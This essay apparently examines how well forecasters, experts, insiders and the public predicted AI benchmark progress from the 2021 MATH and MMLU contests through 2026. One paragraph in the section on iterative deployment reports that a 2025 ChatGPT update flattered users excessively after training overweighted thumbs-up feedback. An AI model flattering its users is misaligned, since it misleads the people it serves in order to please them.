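The MATH result came from Minerva, a model described by Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They built it from PaLM, Google's general language model with 540 billion parameters. When PaLM itself was given four solved problems and prompted to solve others step by step in the same way, it got 8.8% right.

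The Minerva team then continued PaLM's training on research papers and on web pages that contained mathematics. Developers usually strip unusual symbols from web text, which can remove the equations, but the team kept them. The new text was only about 5% as large as PaLM's original training text, but the score rose to 33.6%.

Finally, they had the model solve each problem 64 times, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. Majority voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually only one right answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right on 30% of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time. The right answer will almost always win the vote, even though most attempts are wrong. Voting doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

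The researchers applied the same steps to two smaller versions of PaLM.

| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical training | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva with voting scored almost three times as high as the largest PaLM, which had more than 60 times as many parameters. A forecaster who had correctly predicted only the size of Google's models would have missed most of the improvement.

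Some of the correct answers might have come from bad reasoning, because scores on MATH depend only on the final answer. The researchers checked solutions from the 62-billion-parameter model and found that this happened less than 8% of the time, so it cannot explain much of the gain.

Minerva did not need major advances in model design, outside tools such as a calculator, or a completely different approach. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) noted in *Minerva*, Google's announcement of the model, a common belief that problems like these would require one of the three. The model's main novelty was its collection of mathematical text, and its other components came from recent research. But Google published PaLM in April 2022, and the voting method also dates from that year, so the forecasters of August 2021 could not have known about either.

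Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If it had waited a day, the published record would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic about MATH. But that record was out of date, because it belonged to GPT-2, a model from 2019. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, OpenAI's newest public model, it scored 19.1%. Even without Minerva, the forecasters had underestimated what a model could do, although no published score would have shown it.

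Models beat the MMLU forecast well before its deadline. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60% in December 2021, four months after the forecasts, and Chinchilla raised the record to 67.5% the following March.

### Were these just bad forecasters?

The contest gave people little reason to work hard, since prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how widely they could spread their probabilities on some questions, which may have made forecasters look more certain than they were.

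These problems probably explain only part of the miss. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster, came 70th of 146 in the 2022 contest. He wrote in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* that this was slightly above average despite missing badly on two questions. He later said he would have given high MATH scores more weight if the software had allowed it, but he thought the true result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

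Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score for 2026. They could spread their probabilities however they liked, and they gave only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50.3%. Minerva reached that score four years early.

After Minerva had come out, a reader of Steinhardt's results argued that the forecasters could still have allowed for a sudden jump, but admitted to arguing this in hindsight. In 2021 researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, so nobody knew how much better a serious attempt might do. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had also risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

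### The second round

After the first results, Steinhardt urged researchers to register their own forecasts, and in July 2022 he published his predictions for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) explains how he and his research group arrived at them in a one-hour meeting.

For MATH, they listed possible improvements and guessed how many points each might add. A better method than voting for choosing among Minerva's attempts could add 8 points or more, since the right answer was often among them but didn't get the most votes. More mathematical training might add about 5. They expected a gain of about 21 points if a large organisation made a serious effort. Steinhardt also extended the trend since March 2021, which gave 85%, but he expected progress to slow to about 60% of its earlier pace, which gave 71%. He raised his final estimate to 73% after looking at the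 forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions.

He could make a start on MMLU with simple arithmetic. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but it scored only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva scored 75.0%. These made up 19 of the 57 subjects, so a model as good as the better of the two in every subject would score:

67.5% + (19/57) × (75.0 − 54.9) ≈ 74.2%

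Further improvements would add to that. Steinhardt settled on 82%, allowing for some chance that nobody would publish a better language model that year.

| Forecast for June 2023, made in July 2022 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus users | 74% | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind forecasters | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Both results came from OpenAI's work on GPT-4. Steinhardt's predictions were slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. Seven months later, McAleese used scaling laws to predict 79.4% on MMLU, which was further off.

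The Hypermind forecast for MMLU was again much too low, below even the 74.2% that a developer could have expected from combining two existing models. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, pointed out that these forecasters had until mid-August, a month after he had publicly called their estimate too low. The result still fell far outside their range. They did better on MATH. Steinhardt thought they had beaten him there because they had been more confident and the result was within their range.

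Steinhardt checked whether his predictions had been right for the right reasons. He had expected general improvements in language models to drive progress on MMLU, and they did. For MATH, he guessed that a larger and better-trained model accounted for about 11 points of the gain, and that training GPT-4 to write out its solutions step by step added about 8. He had thought of most of these sources of progress, but forgot that the next models would be trained on more text as well as being larger. He did fairly well for an hour's work, though with only two predictions, some of it may have been luck.

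At least one contestant had inside information. In a comment on Steinhardt's 2023 post, one forecaster said they had entered both Hypermind and a tournament held the same year, but skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result "many months before the public". Someone with that knowledge could have beaten everyone else on the question without being a better forecaster.

Metaculus looks less accurate on a larger set of questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 forecasts that had come due by June 2023. Overall, users were no more likely to forecast too high than too low, but they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts were only a little better than spreading the probability evenly over the plausible range.

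Prieto said the pattern was consistent with AI improving on tests faster than people expected while attention and practical effects lagged behind. He doubted this reading, partly because most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release. The number of papers in a research field is also a poor measure of public demand. OpenAI's staff made the opposite error about attention when they underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT.

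### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides the best direct comparison between specialists and generalists, because both groups answered the same questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and 80 superforecasters. Over four months, participants made forecasts, argued with one another and revised their estimates. The last changes were due on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

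The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long passages of text. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading competition for high-school students, and AI systems first reached gold-medal level there in July 2025.

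| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress, but the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability. The four outcomes were closely linked, because a better language model tends to raise all these scores together. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would therefore have been wrong on every question. Treating the outcomes as independent would greatly exaggerate how wrong people were, since it would imply that the superforecasters gave all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500.

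Part of the experts' advantage came from a single paper. Steinhardt found that in the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the record on the MATH benchmark would still be below 55% in 2024. They had apparently overlooked Minerva, which had just reached 50.3%. The experts' early forecasts were higher, perhaps because they already knew about Minerva. The superforecasters later raised their estimates, and one participant cited Steinhardt's first contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

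The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology in general. In the climate questions, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to be removing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, and superforecasters expected 320,000. The true figure was about 10,000. Experts also predicted more progress in AI than superforecasters did, but there the experts were more accurate.

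By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, most of them not about AI. The two groups were about equally accurate on these 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Those assumptions did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen.

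The experts in the tournament seem to have forecast better than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey from the same summer, many of whom predicted that machines were years away from doing things they could already do. Steinhardt suggests two reasons why researchers did better when they registered forecasts than he had expected from talking to them. People who volunteer for forecasting contests may know more than their colleagues, and they think harder when they have to write down a number and may win money for accuracy. Most survey respondents spent only a short time on each answer.

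### Gates, Hofstadter and a bet about pictures

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had been visiting OpenAI since 2016. In June 2022 he challenged the company to build a model that could get a 5, the highest mark, on the Advanced Placement biology exam without special training on the questions. He wrote in his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun* that he had expected this to take two or three years. At a meeting in September 2022, an early version of GPT-4 got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote six longer answers, and an outside expert gave it a 5.

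Gates had overestimated the wait roughly tenfold. He has consistently said that he expected to wait much longer than he did, but his accounts differ on other points. In the essay, he said he set the challenge because he was so excited about OpenAI's work. In the podcast *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* (August 2023), he recalled dismissing the model as "kind of an idiot savant" and planning to ignore it until it got a 5. Two years later, he told Microsoft Research that OpenAI had needed about six months, twice as long as his earlier dates imply.

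The challenge was also easier than he realised. When he set it, GPT-4 was about two months from the end of its training. OpenAI later reported that GPT-3.5, which developers could already use, scored 4 out of 5 on the same exam. Anyone with API access could therefore have found out that summer that a public model was one point short of Gates's target.

Sal Khan, who runs the online teaching organisation Khan Academy, said on the podcast that OpenAI had asked for Khan Academy's biology questions so that it could "either evaluate or train" the model. Training on them would arguably have broken Gates's condition, but Khan did not say which OpenAI did. Khan had also been sceptical, because he had seen GPT-3 and could not think how to use it. He changed his mind when GPT-4 explained why the answer to a question was correct and then wrote ten more questions like it.

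Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who had mocked GPT-3's answers in 2022, later said he had been naive about how such models could work. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* reports that he had never believed deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction.

Hofstadter was right that signals pass through a GPT model in one direction to produce each token. But each token then becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on its own intermediate steps. Minerva and GPT-3.5 both reasoned much better when they wrote out their working. Hofstadter's exceptional knowledge of theories of thought may have made it harder for him to expect this design to succeed.

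Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than it seemed in 2023. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, an online discussion of his interview, points out that he had expressed similar worries in private since at least 2014, while his public criticism of GPT-2 and GPT-3 circulated widely. People who had read only his published articles would have thought him more confident than he was.

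Scott Alexander, whose analysis of the AI Impacts surveys appeared earlier, bet in the other direction. In mid-2022 image generators could draw a woman, a raven and a key, but often failed to put the raven on the woman's shoulder and the key in its beak. Alexander bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 a model would correctly draw at least three of five such scenes, with ten attempts at each. In September 2022 he claimed he had already won, with pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that the pictures did not meet the conditions, and he withdrew the claim. He won in 2025 with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

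His original guess of three years was therefore quite good, while his announcement after three months was much too early. Although he had specified the exact scenes and the number of attempts in advance, people could still disagree about whether a model had drawn the scenes correctly. A vaguer prediction, such as that image generators would "understand" their instructions, would have been almost impossible to settle.

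### What the public expected

The persuasion tournament also tested a group of educated members of the public. Their forecasts scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, roughly level with the least accurate 3% of participants. That score covers all 38 questions, from nuclear weapons to hydrogen prices. The published summary doesn't give the group's results on AI separately, so they may have expected too much progress from AI or too little.

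Most polls about AI ask whether people like or fear it, not what they think it will be able to do. In a Pew Research Center comparison published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but only 17% of American adults did. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (64%, compared with 39% of the experts). Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may think it more capable than someone who doesn't, so these answers can't show which group expected faster progress.

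A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 comes closer, because it asks experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the same developments. The public has generally expected slower progress than the experts. But in a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, the median American adult expected sentient AI within five years, far sooner than most researchers would have thought plausible. People may expect dramatic machines soon but little change in more ordinary measures, such as the number of self-driving taxis. Both surveys took place after ChatGPT's release, so neither measured what the public expected in early 2022.

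### Who was furthest off?

The size of the errors depended heavily on how recent the forecasters' evidence was. In August 2021, when GPT-3 was still the main public example of a large language model, paid forecasters' predictions for the following summer were 38 points too low on MATH and 10 too low on MMLU. A year later, with Minerva and Chinchilla to work from, Steinhardt and the Metaculus users were within about five points on both. Hypermind's forecasters had the same papers available but still missed MMLU by about 14 points.

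AI experts were less wrong than superforecasters when both groups answered the same questions. Their advantage was modest, since even they gave the actual outcomes only about a one in four chance. It rests on four related questions and may partly reflect general optimism about technology. We can also infer little about insiders from it, because none of these contests scored frontier lab staff separately, and the one participant known to have had GPT-4's MMLU score declined to use it.

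The public did much worse than forecasters or practitioners at forecasting in general, but nobody knows how badly it misjudged language models before ChatGPT. Gates misjudged them even though he had been visiting OpenAI for years.

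## Have later models surprised insiders less, and why?

People at the frontier labs have probably been less surprised by individual models since GPT-4, because they have seen more models at shorter intervals. But they have not become reliably better at predicting where progress will lead. In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026. Ten months later, an OpenAI system solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

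Nobody seems to have surveyed lab staff about how surprised they were, so the evidence comes mostly from interviews. Sam Altman gave the clearest statement in March 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*). When Fridman asked whether there would be more leaps like ChatGPT, Altman answered, "To me, it all feels pretty continuous." Fridman replied that it still felt like leaps from the outside.

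### How small steps reduce surprise

The MMLU scores of five models show how two people can see the same progress and be surprised by different amounts.

| Model | When it became known or available | MMLU score | Rise from the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 44% | – |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 60% | 16 points |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 67.5% | 7.5 points |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 70.0% | 2.5 points |
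| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | 16.4 points |

The score rose from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4. Someone who saw only those two models, and expected GPT-4 to do as well as GPT-3, would have been wrong by 42 points. Someone who also followed the three models in between could have revised their expectations after each one. If they expected GPT-4 to do as well as the model before it, they would have been wrong by about 16 points, the largest rise between any two successive models.

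GPT-4 was a gain of only 11 points to anyone who had also read about Google's Flan-PaLM, which set the previous record of 75.2% in 2022. Insiders can see even smaller steps because they can test a model several times during training.

Small steps can also mislead. The gains in the table shrink from 16 points to 7.5 and then to 2.5, but that pattern came from the order in which companies happened to publish their models. Chinchilla used no more compute than Gopher, whereas GPT-4 used far more than either. Someone who followed every release but knew only the scores could have extended the pattern in 2022, concluded that progress on MMLU was nearly over, and then been shocked by GPT-4.

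### Releasing often, on purpose

OpenAI calls its policy of frequent releases "iterative deployment". Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published a few weeks before GPT-4, argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand new systems, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI also wanted to learn from each release, since "most expert predictions have been wrong so far" and it did not trust itself to plan everything in advance.

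A year after GPT-4, Altman told Fridman that OpenAI had shown the world GPT-1, 2, 3 and 4, instead of working in secret until it reached GPT-5, partly because "AI and surprise don't go together". He said the company's goal was "not to have shock updates to the world". But he took Fridman's impression of sudden leaps as a sign that OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark", and wondered whether it should release GPT-5 differently.

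The policy could do more to reduce surprise among the public than among insiders, who see each model before its release. Insiders instead learn how people use the models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the company's podcast that the doubts before ChatGPT's launch were a reminder of "how wrong we all are when it comes to AI", and that this was why frequent contact with reality mattered.

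OpenAI later made the same point about safety in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which said the company did not assume it could predict every future problem from theory and preferred to take small steps and keep testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* described this as a significant change of view. OpenAI no longer expected AGI to arrive in one dramatic moment and now expected steady improvements.

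Companies also have other motives for releasing often. Mark Chen told the OpenAI podcast in July 2025 that user feedback had become one of the main ways the company improves its models. When users give an answer a thumbs-up, for instance, the company can train the model to produce more answers like it. Turley compared the early releases to hardware, which a company launches rarely and has to get right the first time. He thought ChatGPT had become more like ordinary software, which a company can update constantly, undoing changes if something goes wrong.

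In 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Chen explained that this can happen when developers give too much weight in training to signals like the thumbs-up. He said that only a small fraction of heavy users had flagged the problem and that most people had not noticed it, so a change small enough to absorb easily can also be easy to miss.

Frequent releases presumably also help OpenAI keep customers who might otherwise move to a rival, so it is hard to tell from them how much the company cares about avoiding shocks. Not everyone agrees that releasing models is the cautious choice. Anthropic kept its first chatbot private in 2022 because it feared that a release would speed up the AI race. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits.

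### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

In the same interview, Altman made a rare public forecast that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 (Fortune, 2024). He said he did not know when GPT-5 would come out, but promised an "amazing new model" that year, whatever it was called.

Many people expected GPT-5 in 2024, according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025). OpenAI released several other models first, including GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. The most important change came with o1, the company's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. This lets developers improve the answers by giving the model more time, as well as by training a larger model.

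About six months before o1 appeared, Altman told Fridman that there would be "a new paradigm" for slower thinking, in which a model could use more compute on harder problems. He declined to discuss Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project, and said the company was very interested in better reasoning but had not "cracked the code yet". He may have been describing research already under way, so it is hard to say how much foresight his prediction showed.

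OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *AISN 61*, an AI safety newsletter, describes it as a system that sends simple requests to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. GPT-5 set records on several benchmarks and made fewer factual errors than OpenAI's earlier models.

GPT-5 still got a lukewarm reception. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that OpenAI made it the only option in ChatGPT without warning, but the system that chose between models failed at launch, and the company had to give paying users their old models back. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called it a small step for intelligence. He found it level with rival models on difficult science questions, behind xAI's Grok 4 on abstract puzzles, and ahead on advanced mathematics only by about as much as the trend predicted. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* said that the whole industry had slowed from giant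 leaps to small gains.

GPT-5 was, however, a large improvement on GPT-4. Epoch AI compared this improvement with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 using the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length means how long the task takes skilled people. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's.

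The time horizon rose 36-fold in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, or about 5.2 doublings, and 25-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about 4.6 doublings. It therefore doubled about every six and a half months in the first period and slightly faster in the second. By this measure, Altman's forecast was nearly right.

Altman could not have been right on every measure. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% on MMLU, which left less than 14 points to gain, so no later model could repeat the earlier rise of 42 points. Epoch AI therefore compared benchmark scores using a different set of tests for each period, choosing well-known ones on which the older model had struggled. That makes both gains look large, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the choice of tests was partly subjective. The time horizon avoids some of this difficulty, but it is only one measure, and Altman did not say which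 measure he meant.

GPT-5 seemed disappointing mainly because people compared it with o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. If OpenAI had released nothing between March 2023 and August 2025, the public would have seen reasoning models and more than two years of other improvements all on the same day. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argued soon afterwards that people's expectations had led them to see AI as hitting a wall.

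Individual releases seemed less impressive even as overall progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

### How well people predicted 2025

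Registered forecasts are a better test of surprise than reactions to a launch. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict several AI developments over the following year, including the best score on each of five benchmarks. There were 421 respondents, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. One of the benchmarks, RE-Bench, has its own scale, on which 1 roughly matches a human expert.

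| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
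| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts were off by about 10 points on average. A forecast of no change after o3 would have been off by about 30. The forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, while the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. This was a clear improvement on the 2021 contest, in which paid forecasters underestimated the MATH record by 38 points.

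Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often cited the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in past scores. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. This second mistake was about how companies would behave rather than what models could do.

Scores can still jump when releases are frequent, as the "after o3" column in the table shows. When OpenAI announced o3, the record on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. Anyone who gave a forecast before hearing that news was starting from a much lower record, and the organisers updated the reference scores only several weeks after the survey opened.

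The respondents did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But even from the correct starting figure, the doubling or tripling that many respondents expected would have brought revenue to at most $19.2 billion. By contrast, they overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

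OpenAI's staff had also been much worse at predicting demand for ChatGPT than at predicting GPT-4's loss. In both cases, people could predict the technical measure by extending a trend, but they had little evidence about how the public would respond.

The respondents' success does not mean that the average researcher in the field would have predicted 2025 equally well. AI Digest found most of them through social media and its newsletter, and although 73% said they had some experience in AI, most of those had five years or less. They were also unusually interested in AI and expected fast progress. Half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

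### The surprises of 2026

OpenAI kept releasing models frequently in 2026, with GPT-5.6 in the summer, GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Greg Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was the first model the company had trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors. By December, Astra's main rivals were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4.

The most dramatic rise on a benchmark came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that work like small video games without instructions. The player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the puzzles, but leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026.

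Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning across requests and condenses long conversations. On 96% of the levels, Astra used fewer moves than the median human test-taker.

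In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) points out that it did so only with the special setup. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. The setup changed the score by about 30 points, so even someone who knew exactly how good the model was could have predicted the score badly.

The ARC-AGI-3 results show how quickly scores can rise. However, no insider seems to have published a dated forecast for the benchmark, so we can't tell from the results whether anyone inside the labs was surprised.

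An insider forecast for mathematics was much too cautious. In *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" that systems would make more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond", though it added that it could be wrong.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of them in 2000. In *Noam Brown*, an interview the following week, Patel (2026) said that OpenAI had used 10,000 AI agents, which produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Patel estimated that a person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to produce as much.

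OpenAI's forecast can be partly defended, because the company did not define a "very small" discovery and its confidence about 2028 did not rule out success in 2026. But a solution to a problem that mathematicians had worked on for decades is hard to call very small. OpenAI was also forecasting its own research only a year or so ahead, with access to models and results that nobody else had.

The reason may be that OpenAI had no trend to extend. Noam Brown, who helped build OpenAI's first reasoning models, told Patel that models do better on almost any reasoning test when they have longer to think. A lab can therefore get some idea of what later models will do quickly by letting a current model run for a very long time. But a single model cannot think for three years, so OpenAI had many agents work at once, and Brown admitted that the company did not have "very good science" on doing this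 at such a scale. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss from a series of smaller models, but it had no equally reliable way to predict how well thousands of agents would do on a proof.

The interview's headline is a quote from the conversation, "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI." This implies that OpenAI had underestimated AI before, but the remark may have been about a security incident they also discussed, not mathematics.

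People outside the labs were no better at predicting the mathematical results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Spread evenly over the roughly 15 years, that chance would be only about 4% for 2026. An expert who thought success more likely later in the period would have given 2026 even less.

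In November 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next Millennium problem before people do, on a question posted by isinlor (2020). On another Metaculus question, about when an AI working independently would solve one, the median forecast as late as June 2026 was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, though, and the question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

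In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt made a bet about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a leading mathematics journal. He conceded in 2026, according to *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, an article Be Giant published in August, before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it had improved at mathematics.

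As he describes that improvement, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024, then won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium problem in 2026. His account overstates the early progress, because OpenAI had already reported a score of 69.6% on the competition problems in MATH by the middle of 2023. Still, going from Olympiad gold to a Millennium problem took little more than a year.

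Patel had followed AI closely for years and interviewed many of the people who build it. He saw nearly every public step but still did not foresee what would happen in 2026. He could not have tested the model that OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes, because it was unreleased. A policy of frequent releases cannot prepare outsiders for results from unreleased models.

### Being used to the steps and knowing where they lead

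A person who gets used to each new model may still be bad at forecasting. Suppose an insider has learned from past releases that the time horizon doubles every six months, and then growth becomes 40% faster, as it did in METR's data in late 2024. If the next model arrives three months later, the insider expects its time horizon to be 1.41 times as long as the last one's, but it is about 1.62 times as long. The insider could easily dismiss that 15% difference as noise.

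The same mistake grows much larger over three years, with the insider's old trend giving a 64-fold increase and the faster one about 340-fold. An insider who adjusted after each release might never feel more than mildly surprised, yet could have made a three-year forecast that was too low by a factor of five.

Brockman told Stratechery about one way OpenAI had misjudged how progress would happen. He said that two years earlier, the company would have thought a capable assistant needed to take in an enormous amount of text at once. In 2024 Altman had imagined models that could one day take in several billion tokens, enough to hold everything a person had ever written or said. He was talking about the distant future and may still be right, but models with shorter limits did better than OpenAI expected by writing notes for themselves and reading them later, a simple approach that Brockman said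 "goes unreasonably far".

Insiders seem to have forecast the overall pace of progress better than most other people. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, much as they had in the 2022 tournament. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that when a company leader said something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

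This is the best recent evidence that access to unreleased models helps, but Todd was not a neutral judge. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, although he also judged his own forecasts too slow. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, whatever they believe. When almost everyone else guesses too low, people who always predict rapid progress will look well informed.

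AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists several failed predictions by company leaders, including Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, it counted only one as a success. However, the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and five is too few for a reliable success rate.

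The failed predictions nevertheless suggest where insiders go wrong. Amodei and Altman expected AI to change people's work sooner than it did, while OpenAI expected significant discoveries later than they came. Patel's essay offers a possible reason. In mathematics, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems and let them keep trying until they find a solution. Most jobs lack such clear tests, and employers need time to change how work is done. Insiders may have known how quickly their models were improving overall without knowing which activities would benefit first.

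OpenAI wrote in *Built for broad benefit* in 2026 that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Patel cites an Anthropic report that its model Claude already "leads" more than 26% of that company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. The two companies may not mean the same thing by these phrases, but Anthropic's figure suggests that OpenAI's forecast could also turn out to be too slow.

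Close observers of the same releases still disagree about what comes next. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, gives a better than even chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But Erdil does expect that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
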